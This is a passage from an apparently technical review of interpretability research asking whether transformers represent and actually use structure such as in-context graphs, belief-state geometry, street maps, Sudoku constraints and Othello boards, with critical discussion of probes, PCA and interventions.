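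Testing the model on steps that are missing from the walk would show more directly whether it uses a map. In the 4×4 grid, "milk" has four neighbours: "house", "bird", "sand" and "plane". Suppose the walk has visited all five words and has stepped between "milk" and each neighbour except "sand". The researcher would then shift the last word's hidden state to the position of "milk" along the leading components. A lookup of past steps would favour the three words that have appeared next to "milk", while a model that uses positions on the grid should also favour "sand".

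The length of the walk is hard to choose in this test. After 1,400 tokens, the missing step would have had dozens of chances to appear, so the model could reasonably treat that edge as absent from the graph. After 50 tokens, the walk has crossed each edge only about twice on average, so a missing step means little, but the grid is not yet clear in the plots. The best test would use a length between these two and many different walks, each with a different missing edge.

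## Can the model use the geometry for other tasks?

If the model's only task is to continue a random walk, it is hard to tell whether it has learned a map or a table of observed word pairs, even with interventions on the hidden states. A better test is a question whose answer doesn't appear directly in the walk.

In the grid of Park and colleagues, "plane" is two places below "house", and "mango" is two places below "sand". Suppose we give a model a walk over this grid, then these two pairs as examples, and ask which word goes with "apple". The right answer is "car". A model with only a table of neighbouring words could get from "apple" to "car" in two steps, but it could also get to "box" or "milk". It would have to combine many other pairs to work out which of the three lies in the same direction as the examples. A model with a map could find the answer from the positions alone.

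The section "How strong is the evidence when the geometry is predicted in advance?" covers research on similar questions in transformers trained on a single environment. In the experiments below, the structure appears only in the prompt.

### Pairs of words that never occurred together

Predicting an unseen pair of words is a mild form of transfer, because the task is still to continue the walk. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Google's Gemma-2-27B. Each place on a 4×4 grid had four words of similar meaning, such as four animals or four foods, and each visit showed one of them at random. The walk left out some of the word pairs that would link neighbouring places. After about 2,000 tokens, the model still distinguished these unseen neighbours from words at non-neighbouring places, though less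 clearly than for pairs it had seen.

This rules out a table of exact word pairs. But the four words at each place have similar meanings, so the model could treat them as interchangeable. If "bread" has followed several animals, it is a reasonable guess after another animal. Making that guess requires knowing the categories of words, but not the layout of the grid.

The same study measured how straight the path of hidden states is from one token to the next. On a 6×6 grid with one word per place, the path became straighter as the context grew, and the model gave valid neighbours higher scores. Straightness and these scores had a correlation of 0.99 across five context lengths. This is weak evidence that one depends on the other, because any two quantities that rise steadily with context would correlate strongly over five points. When the task was to name a country's capital, the path through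 the answer did not become straighter with more examples. Hosseini and colleagues made no interventions.

### Continuing the walk after an interruption

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori and colleagues asked whether models can use the geometry outside the walk that produced it. They tested three instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo-2-13B. The graphs were grids and lines, both in sizes of 16 and 25 words. The prompts for the lines were random pairs of neighbours, as with the ring of Park and colleagues.

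The researchers measured how well the class means match the graph using distance correlation and their version of the normalised Dirichlet energy. Distance correlation compares the distance between two words' class means with the number of steps between the words on the graph. It reflects whether words far apart on the graph have distant class means, as well as whether neighbours have close ones. For each model and graph, the researchers then used the context length with the highest distance correlation in two late layers. These lengths ranged from 100 to 1,600.

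Their first experiment used two kinds of prompt. In the Prefilled condition, the walk is the beginning of the model's own reply, so the model only has to continue it. In the Instruction condition, the walk is part of the user's message and the model has to write an answer marker before the next word, so several formatting tokens separate the last word of the walk from the prediction.

Across 1,000 placements of the words, the models reliably predicted a valid word in the Prefilled condition but struggled in the Instruction condition. The geometry was about equally good in both, and if anything slightly better in the Instruction condition. Walks of 1,500 steps did not help. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely "inert", meaning present but unused.

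The result shows that a clear grid is not enough for good predictions, as did the earlier finding that the grid survives the removal of the top induction heads. It also fits the view that induction heads make the predictions by finding earlier occurrences of the current token. In the Instruction condition, the current token is the answer marker, which never occurred in the walk, so the model would first have to retrieve the walk's last word. This lookup would therefore fail after an interruption even if the model had never used the geometry to make predictions.

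### Applying a rule to the graph

The second experiment, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modeling, uses questions like the one about "apple" above. After the walk, the prompt contains examples of a rule, such as "one step down" or "two steps down", and the model has to apply the rule to a new word. On the 5×5 grid, a third rule moves two places in one direction and one in the other. Most prompts have ten examples, but the two-step rule on the 4×4 grid has six, because only eight words have another word two places below them.

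All four models did badly. Some of the better results were about 40% on the 4×4 grid, for both the one-step and the two-step rule, but even these need little knowledge of the grid:

- For the one-step rule, Lepori and colleagues calculate that guessing any word seen next to the one in question would be right 33% of the time. If the guesser also avoids words that the examples have already given as answers, this rises to about 59% (own calculation).
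- For the two-step rule, the six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another. A guess among the remaining three is right 33% of the time.

To test whether the models failed because they could not infer the rule from the examples, the researchers replaced the walk with a list of every word's coordinates. Some models then exceeded 75% on the 4×4 grid, so inferring the rule was not the main obstacle for them.

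Lepori and colleagues also compared hidden states for the same words in the walk and in the examples. The energy was higher in the examples, so the hidden states matched the graph less well there. Neighbour mixing predicts that the grid will fade like this as soon as the walk ends, because in the examples a previous-token head mostly copies from a formatting label instead of a neighbour on the graph.

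Four commercial models from 2025 that reason in writing before they answer (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5) did better on the lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on the grids. The two Gemini models answered almost perfectly when the prompt included the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, these two often, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. Outside researchers can't see the four models' hidden states, so the results don't show whether the models used the geometry of those states to answer.

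### Structures stated in words

Models handle stated coordinates better than a walk, which raises the question of what a statement does to the geometry. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave models a new order for the days of the week in words and told them that the normal order doesn't apply. They recorded the hidden state at the end of a question about each day, just before the answer, at a layer three quarters of the way through the model. For each day, they averaged these states over six wordings and over questions that asked for the day one to six steps later.

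Their measure ranks all pairs of days by how much their averaged hidden states differ, ranks them again by their distance around a ring, and correlates the two rankings. A value of 1 means that the hidden states follow that ring's order exactly.

| Model | Match with the stated order | Match with the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-4 E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.67 | −0.01 |
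| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.10 | 0.44 |

In all but the last of these models, the stated order replaced the calendar order. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that the calendar order stayed in the leading components, because they gave the model pairs of neighbouring days instead of a rule and read the hidden states at the days themselves. David and Fomin also found the calendar order at that position, and found the stated order only towards the end of the sentence.

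Similar rings appeared for months and clock hours, but averaging alone could produce those rings. Suppose each hidden state contained only a vector for the correct answer, and the 12 vectors had nothing in common. The average for a month would then combine the six months that follow it in the stated order. Adjacent months would share five of these six, months two places apart would share four, and opposite months would share none, so the averages would form a perfect ring (own calculation). With seven days, any two averages would share five of six answers, so this effect can't explain the ring of days. A weaker ring of days also appeared when the prompt only mentioned the day, without a question about the order.

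A statement can also change the type of structure. When David and Fomin declared the same seven days to be a family tree, the hidden states grouped by level, with a correlation of 0.67 in the larger Gemma model and 0.68 in the larger Qwen model. Trees of everyday nouns with no natural order gave similar results. However, parents and children were the farthest apart, so the geometry separates the levels but doesn't reproduce the tree. In a tree of seven words, each word's role in the prompt already reveals its level, because the root appears only as a parent, the bottom words only as children, and the words between them as both.

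To test whether the model uses the stated order, David and Fomin replaced the hidden state of the day being asked about with that of another day from the same prompt. In Gemma-4 31B, the answer then always became the day after the substituted one, following the new order if the prompt stated one and the calendar if it didn't. A random vector of the same length produced this answer only at chance level.

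The experiment shows that, up to about the middle of the model, the hidden state at that word determines which day the question is about, and that later steps apply the order from the prompt. David and Fomin rightly conclude that the model does not use a fixed table from its training. But the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the ring, because the intervention has much the same effect as replacing "Monday" with "Thursday" in the question. A model could then look up what follows "Thursday" in the stated list.

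Questions about more than one step are again more informative, because both large models always found the next day in the new order. When they had to answer at once, their accuracy averaged over one to six steps was only 0.57 (Gemma) and 0.44 (Qwen). This implies about 0.48 and 0.33 for two to six steps (own calculation), where chance is 0.14. On the ordinary calendar, both stayed close to perfect at every number of steps. When the prompt made them go through the new order one day at a time, they scored 1.00 and 0.99. So a ring in the hidden states did not let them jump several places along it, and looking up the next day repeatedly was enough to answer the questions.

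David and Fomin acknowledge that their evidence is limited to one late layer and a small geometry of at most twelve averages (although their largest tree has 31 words). The measure compares only rankings of distances, and the substitution doesn't identify which direction in the hidden states carries the order.

### Three explanations for a failure

A model that traces a graph well but can't answer questions about it may fail for any of three reasons:

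- The representation is missing. The hidden states do not encode the graph at the point where the model needs it. They may encode it in the walk but not at the word in the question.
- The representation is present but unread. The hidden states encode the graph there, but no later layer has learned to use it for this kind of question.
- The prompt does not call for the representation. The model could use the graph, but nothing tells it that the examples have anything to do with the walk.

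Low accuracy is compatible with all three explanations. Lepori and colleagues tested the last one by putting three solved tasks into one prompt, each with a 500-step walk over the same 5×5 grid and three examples of the rule. The models still did poorly, but three solved tasks may be too few, so the result doesn't exclude this explanation.

### Do worked demonstrations make the model use the graph?

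*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, by Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, uses up to 32 demonstrations. Each contains a walk, examples of the two-step rule, and a solved question. The words change places from one demonstration to the next, so the model can't copy an answer. The graphs include grids, a triangular grid, and a torus (a grid whose opposite edges are joined).

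Accuracy rose with demonstrations in nine models from seven families. In the three Qwen3 models studied most closely, it rose even when the demonstrations used other types of graph. GPT-6.1-Terra, a closed model, exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations, without writing out its reasoning first.

To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers trained a probe to find a plane (or, for the torus, a four-dimensional subspace) in which neighbouring words are close together. On the 4×4 grid, at layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, the probe distinguished neighbours from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. The demonstrations therefore did not make the graph clearer in the walk, only at the words in the examples, where the energy fell.

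Adding demonstrations also changed the plane in which the probe found the graph. At the last layer, the planes for 0 and 16 demonstrations overlapped by 0.19, on a scale where 1 means the same plane, while those for 16 and 32 overlapped by 0.88. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the later layers can read the new plane more easily. The change in plane alone doesn't show this, because adding thousands of tokens of context could change the hidden states in many ways.

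Their intervention removed the graph's subspace from the words of the final walk. Because other directions might still encode the graph, they repeated this 20 times, training a new probe and removing its subspace each time. The control changed a random subspace, perpendicular to the graph's, by the same amount. The table shows how much the log probability of the correct answer fell, averaged over the five graphs. I calculated these averages from the published values.

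| Model | Graph removed, no demonstrations | Graph removed, 16 demonstrations | Random control, no demonstrations | Random control, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.134 | 0.125 | 0.269 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.061 | 0.143 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.012 | 0.062 | 0.116 | 0.050 |
| Average | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.176 | 0.062 |

The researchers subtract the effect of the control intervention from the effect of removing the graph. This difference rose with demonstrations in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and 12 of the increases were statistically significant. They conclude that demonstrations make the model rely more on the graph.

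On average, however, the correct answer lost about 8% of its probability when the graph was removed, both with and without demonstrations. The difference from the control rose because the control became less harmful. The researchers' reading could still be right if demonstrations make a model less sensitive to any disturbance, since the harm from removing the graph did not shrink as the control's did. But the control adds a disturbance as well as removing information, because a random subspace contains little of the difference between words, and that small component has to be enlarged many times to match the size of the change. This may be why the control was twice as harmful as removing the graph when there were no demonstrations. The clearest support for greater use of the graph comes from Qwen3-14B, where the effect of removing it rose from 0.012 to 0.062.

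These measured effects may be too low because the removal was incomplete. After 20 rounds, a new probe at layer 20 of Qwen3-4B still reached an AUROC of about 0.70 without demonstrations.

Elimination is a bigger problem for the study's conclusion. The examples and the question again leave only three possible answers on the 4×4 grid, and the models chose one of these three more often as the number of demonstrations grew. Matsutani and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to this shortcut. When they shuffled the words in the final walk, which removes most of the information about the graph, the Qwen3 models were nearly as accurate as before. The closed models became clearly less accurate, so they must use the order of the walk. The best behavioural evidence therefore comes from the closed models, whose hidden states nobody outside the companies can examine, while the interventions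 were done on models that improved mostly without using that order.

Lepori and colleagues' result still holds, but the study limits it to some prompts. Models still do badly without demonstrations, but with enough demonstrations, some can answer questions that go beyond the observed pairs. It is not known whether they do so through the geometry in a PCA plot. The study's walks also had only 48 to 80 steps, far fewer than most of Lepori and colleagues' walks, so nobody has tested whether demonstrations help as much once a long walk has produced a clear grid.

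### How to separate the three explanations

A decisive experiment needs an open model that does noticeably worse when the walk is shuffled, and questions that the model can't answer by elimination. On a 5×5 grid with three examples of the two-step rule, the examples and the question use at most seven words, so a random guess among the grid's other words would be right at most 6% of the time (own calculation).

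The researcher would keep the walk and the question fixed, and vary whether the prompt contains demonstrations and whether the word in the question keeps its own hidden state or has it replaced with that word's mean hidden state from the walk, which carries the grid. As a control, the researcher would use the word's mean from a shuffled walk, to test whether the replacement itself has an effect. In each case, a probe on the question's words would test whether the grid is present.

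| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| The probe finds no graph at the question, and inserting the class mean raises accuracy without demonstrations | The representation was missing where the model needed it |
| The probe finds the graph with and without demonstrations, but only demonstrations raise accuracy, and removing the graph then undoes the gain | The prompt did not call for the representation |
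| The probe finds the graph, but neither demonstrations nor the class mean raises accuracy, although the model can apply the rule to stated coordinates | The representation is present but unread |

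## How strong is the evidence when the geometry is predicted in advance?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers saw a shape in the hidden states and then looked for an explanation. They can instead start with the process that generates the data, calculate what shape the hidden states should have, and then look for it. This prevents them from picking the most suggestive of 96 plots and deciding afterwards what it resembles. A match is stronger evidence if the predicted shape is intricate, because almost any smooth data can produce an arc or a circle, but few processes would produce a particular fractal with every context at its calculated place.

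We can't use a successful prediction to choose between two theories that predict the same shape, as energy minimisation and neighbour mixing do in graph tracing. So for each prediction, we need to ask what else would have produced the same result.

### Belief states

This approach to transformers began with Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They generated training data with hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each step, and an observer sees only the tokens. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. If the current belief is the row of probabilities $\eta$, the belief after token $x$ is

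$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Dividing by the denominator, which is the probability of seeing $x$, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Their main example, the Mess3 process, has three hidden states and three tokens. With the parameters from a later paper by the same group, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.70 or moves to each other state with probability 0.15. It then emits the token matching its new state with probability 0.60 and each other token with probability 0.20.

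Suppose the belief is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) for states 0, 1 and 2, and the next token is 1. After the move, but before the observer sees the token, the probabilities are 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. Multiplying each by its state's probability of emitting token 1 gives 0.096, 0.156 and 0.052, which add up to 0.304. Dividing by this total gives the new belief, (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The table shows it alongside the beliefs for other short contexts (own calculation).

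| Tokens seen | Belief in states 0, 1 and 2 | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 0, 0 | 0.73, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 0, 1 | 0.32, 0.51, 0.17 | 0.33 |

### A fractal in the residual stream

Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it, and the next token does the same to the result. The beliefs for all possible contexts therefore form a fractal of nested triangles.

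Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded its hidden states, which have 64 numbers each. They labelled every hidden state with the belief an ideal observer would hold at that point, and fitted a linear regression from hidden states to beliefs. The last layer's hidden states closely reproduced the fractal when projected onto a plane identified by the regression.

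A regression is a probe that searches for the predicted shape, so this result doesn't tell us whether a PCA plot of the first two components would show the fractal. The regression is unlikely to have forced unrelated hidden states into the shape, though one with enough freedom could. Sequences of ten tokens, each one of three kinds, give 59,049 different contexts, and 64 unrelated numbers per context would explain only about 0.1% of the variation in their beliefs (own calculation).

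Controls by Shai and colleagues support the claim that the hidden states encode the predicted fractal. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs was about as accurate on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which keeps the fractal in the labels but breaks its link to the hidden states, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. They also repeated the analysis at several stages of training and found that the fractal emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not create it.

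### What next-token prediction would produce anyway

A model that had learned to predict Mess3 well could hardly avoid having the fractal in its last layer. With the parameters above, the probability that the next token is 0 equals 0.26 plus 0.22 times the belief in state 0, and the same formula holds for the other two tokens and their states (own calculation). Beliefs and next-token probabilities are therefore linear functions of each other. The last hidden state has to encode the logarithms of these probabilities, which bends the fractal slightly but keeps its structure.

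The theory is easier to test on processes where different beliefs lead to the same next-token probabilities. One simple process emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. After seeing nothing, "01" or "10", an observer expects 0 and 1 with equal probability, but holds a different belief about the position in the cycle each time. The differences between these beliefs affect only predictions of later tokens.

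Shai and colleagues used a more complicated process of this kind, in which every third bit is the exclusive-or of the two random bits before it. It has 36 belief states, many of which share their next-token probabilities. They recovered the predicted geometry by regression on the hidden states of all layers joined into one vector, but not from the last layer or any other single layer. Distances between belief states in this fitted representation matched the theoretical distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities.

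The gap between 0.95 and 0.31 is partly a product of the method, because the regression was fitted to reproduce the beliefs. But the good fit establishes that the hidden states contain distinctions that predicting the next token doesn't require. The paper also cites a hand-built transformer that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so a linear form isn't inevitable.

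These extra distinctions still help prediction, because a model that discards them will make worse predictions a few tokens later, and training penalises errors at every position. The experiment therefore rules out a model that keeps only the information needed to predict the next token. It leaves open whether the model could use its beliefs for anything other than predicting tokens. It also did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like the formula above.

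In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how transformers perform the update. Attention heads process the context in parallel and cannot apply the formula one token at a time, so the researchers adapted the equations accordingly. From the adapted equations they predicted the intermediate geometry, the attention pattern and the vectors that the heads write. Many different networks could predict the next token equally well, so agreement at this level of detail is much harder to explain by prediction accuracy alone.

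### Separate subspaces for independent parts

Theory can also predict how many dimensions the transformer's hidden states should use. Two processes with two states each have four combinations of states, so a belief about the combination takes three numbers. If the processes are independent, one number for each process is enough. For five independent processes with three states each, a joint representation takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate representations take 5 × 2 = 10 in total.

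Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on this case in *Transformers learn factored representations*. Three of the five processes, or factors, were versions of Mess3. The other two were "Bloch walks", which no finite hidden Markov model can generate but whose state also fits in three numbers. At every step, the five outputs together determined one of 432 tokens. The tokens were arbitrary integers, so nothing in the input revealed that there were five parts.

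The main test used PCA to count the components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the hidden states. The count fell from about 100 before training to 11 after, close to the predicted 10 and far from the 135 that a joint representation would need. The main model's hidden states had 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

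The 2026 team found each factor's subspace by holding the outputs of the other four factors fixed and varying only that factor. To remove the contribution of the other four, they subtracted the average hidden state for each fixed setting, then ran PCA on what remained. The first two components gave a plane for that factor. Each plane came from a separate PCA, so the method did not force the planes to be perpendicular.

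Overlap here is the average squared cosine of the principal angles, which is 0 for orthogonal planes and 1 for identical ones. The planes overlapped substantially at first, and the overlap fell for all ten pairs of factors. Even two random planes in 120 dimensions would have an average overlap of only 0.017 (own calculation), so the change during training is again more informative than the final value.

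A second measure compares the number of dimensions the five factors needed when counted separately (14) and when pooled (12). The researchers take this as a sign of approximate orthogonality, but it is a weaker sign than they suggest, because dimensions can add up even when the factors are not orthogonal. For example, two lines that meet at 30 degrees also span two dimensions together.

Some of this geometry follows from the way transformers produce their output. Because the factors are independent, the probability of a token $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its five parts $z_1, \dots, z_5$, and its logarithm is a sum:

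$$\log p(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{5} \log p_n(z_n)$$

The model's scores have to match these logarithms, up to a constant. The three parts with three possible outputs contribute two dimensions each to the scores, and the two parts with four contribute three each, for a total of 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. In the space with one axis per token, the contributions of different parts are also exactly perpendicular (own calculation). Matching the logarithms therefore favors a last layer that uses about a dozen dimensions divided into perpendicular groups, even in a network with no general bias toward separating the world into parts. The table of token embeddings also has about 12 important dimensions, arranged by the outputs of the five parts.

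The effect of making the factors dependent varies with the kind of dependence. In one experiment, the factors formed a chain in which each one's behaviour depended on the outputs of those before it. Because the token reveals all the outputs, the observer can still track each factor separately. The network again used about 10 dimensions.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so beliefs about different factors become correlated, and tracking each factor separately loses information. At every noise level, the network's representations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but slowly expanded when there was more. Shai and colleagues interpret this as an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that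 the network tends to learn separate representations even when they make its predictions somewhat less accurate. Another possible explanation is that separate beliefs account for most of the achievable improvement, in which case any gradual learner would acquire them first.

The theory applies to processes that run at the same time, so it does not directly predict separate planes for a grid and a ring whose walks alternate in the prompt, as they do in the experiment by Kowalyshyn and colleagues.

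### A map of Manhattan

Researchers can also specify a street map before they examine a model. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next direction in taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was written as an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "N" or "SW". The best model chose legal turns 99% of the time. But when they reconstructed a map from its routes, the map contained many impossible streets, and they concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real one.

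In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the hidden states of the model trained on random walks, which has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per hidden state. They represented each intersection by the model's average hidden state when a taxi is there, minus the overall average. Then they tested whether these vectors behave like places on a map.

| Test | Result | Comparison |
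|---|---|---|
| Identify the taxi's current intersection | 99.7% | |
| Move the taxi to another intersection by editing its hidden state | 93.0% | 8.0% with random intersections, 0% without an edit |
| Insert an intersection and a move, and find the next intersection | 76.6% | about 0.02% by chance (own calculation) |
| Read from the hidden state where each legal move would lead | 89.2% | 0.03% with shuffled answers |
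| Predict latitude and longitude (R²) | 0.988 for both | 0.534 and 0.474 in an untrained network |

In the second test, the destination was one move away from both the real and the substituted intersection, but in different directions. The edit succeeded if the model chose the correct move from the substituted intersection. The prompt never names the intersections along the way, so unlike in graph tracing, the model can't copy this answer from earlier text.

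The 4,516 intersections have only 104 different sets of legal moves, so the model distinguishes many places that allow the same next moves. The method also does not find a map in every network. When Beckmann and colleagues applied it to two models trained on shorter, more direct routes, they scored 23.5% and 12.2% on the test of where moves lead.

The streets were a target fixed in advance, but the researchers found other parts of the mechanism by exploring. One is a "goal compass", a plane in which the angle encodes the direction of the destination. The evidence for it is an intervention rather than a prediction. When they removed the compass, the model reached distant destinations in 23% of rides instead of 94%, but at least 99.5% of its moves were still legal. Removing a random plane made no difference. The researchers show only that a probe can read latitude and longitude, not that the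 model uses them.

A PCA plot would probably not have shown the map of Manhattan, and someone who looked for it only in the first two components could easily have concluded that there was none. It takes 244 components to capture 90% of the variance among the intersections' vectors. The vectors also group mainly by legal moves and only weakly by location, so two distant intersections with the same exits can have more similar vectors than two neighbouring ones.

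The model takes impossible turns even though its map is accurate. Beckmann and colleagues trace these errors to superposition, in which a model stores more directions than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Each intersection's vector is on average only 48 degrees from the nearest vector for another intersection. When the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make another intersection's vector stronger, and the model then favours moves that are legal there. This happens mostly on long rides that are still far from their destination. Such states made up 5.4% of test states but only 0.1% of training states, and they accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves.

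Reinforcing the correct position after every move raised the share of rides without illegal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a harder test, in which the researchers repeatedly forced the taxi off its route, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The correction prevented about two thirds of the ordinary failures but only about a quarter of those after detours (own calculation). Interference is therefore a good explanation for the ordinary failures, but either the correction was too weak to prevent most failures after detours or something else also goes wrong there.

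### Rows, columns and boxes in Sudoku

Sudoku allows two plausible predictions about how hidden states represent the grid. A solver fills a 9×9 grid so that each row, column and 3×3 box contains every digit once. Earlier studies of board games found hidden states that represent the board square by square, which suggests one representation per cell. The rules of Sudoku instead suggest one per row, column and box.

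Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the solution steps of 2.7 million puzzles. It solved 97.5% of new puzzles completely. They then trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the given clues:

| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The digit in a cell | 81 | about 80% |
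| Whether a digit is still possible in a cell | 729 | 100% |
| Whether a digit is already present in a row, column or box | 243 | 100% |

The probes' directions are evidence for rows, columns and boxes rather than cells, despite the perfect score in the second row. If each cell's direction were the sum of three equally long, perpendicular vectors, one each for its row, column and box, the directions of two cells that share one of these would have a cosine of 1/3. For cells that share two, the cosine would be 2/3 (own calculation). Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to zero for cells that share none.

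The researchers tested for rows, columns and boxes only after trying the contents of cells and then the possible digits. But trying three hypotheses can't explain a perfect score on 243 probes, and the rules of Sudoku had fixed the 27 groups in advance.

A digit appears at most once in a row, so its presence there is just a sum over nine possible clues. By Li and colleagues' criterion, representing this information is not a "learned" world model, because an equally simple function could compute it from the input. The contents of cells are just as easy to compute, but the hidden states represent them less well, and this difference is the informative result. The model's width may contribute to it, since 243 separate facts fit easily into 576 numbers but 729 do not.

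To test whether the model uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the hidden state to indicate that the digit the model was about to place was already in the row, column and box. The model's first choice changed in 99% of cases. For edits in the third and fourth layers, about three quarters of the new choices were valid placements on the original board, so the edit did more than disrupt the model's predictions.

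### One network, several rule sets

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on pairs of games to see whether a network builds a separate world model for each. In Othello, players capture enclosed pieces by flipping them to their own colour. In NoMidFlip, players flip only the two outermost pieces of an enclosed line. In DelFlank, players start from a different position, remove enclosed pieces and have looser rules for legal moves. Iago is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

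The researchers trained a set of probes for each game to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", then compared the probes' directions. They also looked for a rotation of the 512-dimensional space that would make the two sets coincide.

| Ordinary Othello compared with | Cosine before rotation | Cosine after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 | slightly higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
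| Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random directions | about 0.03 | 0.68 |

Fitting a rotation makes even random directions look similar, so the last row serves as a baseline. The value for Iago is far above it. Before rotation, the directions for Iago are almost perpendicular to those for ordinary Othello, although both describe the same game. Nearly perpendicular directions therefore do not prove that a model has two different structures.

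For NoMidFlip and DelFlank, Chawla and colleagues also used probe directions from one game to edit the board encoded in the other game's hidden states. This redirected the predicted moves almost as well as using the game's own directions, so the network largely shares one board representation between the two games. Perhaps it can do this because only one set of rules applies at a time. In the experiments on factored representations, the independent factors were all active at once, and they settled into separate subspaces.

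Many openings are legal in both games, so the network must still infer which game is being played. For NoMidFlip, the difference between its representations of a square in the two games is roughly proportional to how often the rules disagree about that square (R² of 0.95 in the last layer). A small circuit around the fourth and fifth layers determines which rules the network applies. In ambiguous positions, among moves legal in only one game, those legal in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability. Steering the circuit changed this to 68% or 1%, depending on the direction, while steering a similar attention head outside the circuit had no effect.

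The result is different for DelFlank, whose random games almost never remain legal in ordinary Othello beyond about 12 moves. A longer sequence that is legal in both games therefore almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello. On such sequences, probes in the fifth layer recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering the second layer towards DelFlank raised the accuracy for its board to just 77%, so the network seems to stop representing the less likely board early. What the network represents depends on what helps to predict the next move in its training data, and it can represent a board poorly even when that board is compatible with every move so far.

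### From known generators to language models

All of these networks are small by current standards, and each learned an artificial world whose rules the researchers knew. The belief-state experiments of 2024 used worlds with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, nobody can write down the hidden states, let alone calculate the ideal belief. Shai and colleagues expect natural language to have more hidden states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a language model would have to compress its beliefs in a way the theory doesn't yet specify.

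Without a calculated target, researchers have to search for likely shapes again, and they face the same problems as before. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents in text representations. As the paper notes, several features can form such a shape just by covering different parts of one variable, without encoding a mixture of beliefs. The main test is therefore whether a position within the shape predicts more than the best single feature does. Of 13 candidates, three passed on examples near the corners and four on examples in the interior, while none of the artificial null candidates passed either version. Only one candidate also had support from an intervention.

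A compromise is to plant a known process in ordinary-looking text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) steers a language model with eight features arranged in a ring, switching over time from one feature to a neighbouring one, and trains a new 110-million-parameter model on the output. One control model was trained on text steered with the same eight features, but with each switch equally likely to go to any of the other seven. If a ring appeared in both models, it could not come from the order of the switches.

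Interventions on language models face the same difficulty as the Mess3 fractal, because beliefs contain the next-token prediction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) steers hidden states towards a chosen belief and checks whether the output follows, but steering the prediction alone could have the same effect. The study therefore also steers along directions that change the belief but not the next-token probabilities, and reports a distinctive effect on the model's later representations. This kind of comparison suits any geometry derived from optimal prediction, because only a change that leaves the immediate prediction alone can show whether the model does anything else with the belief.
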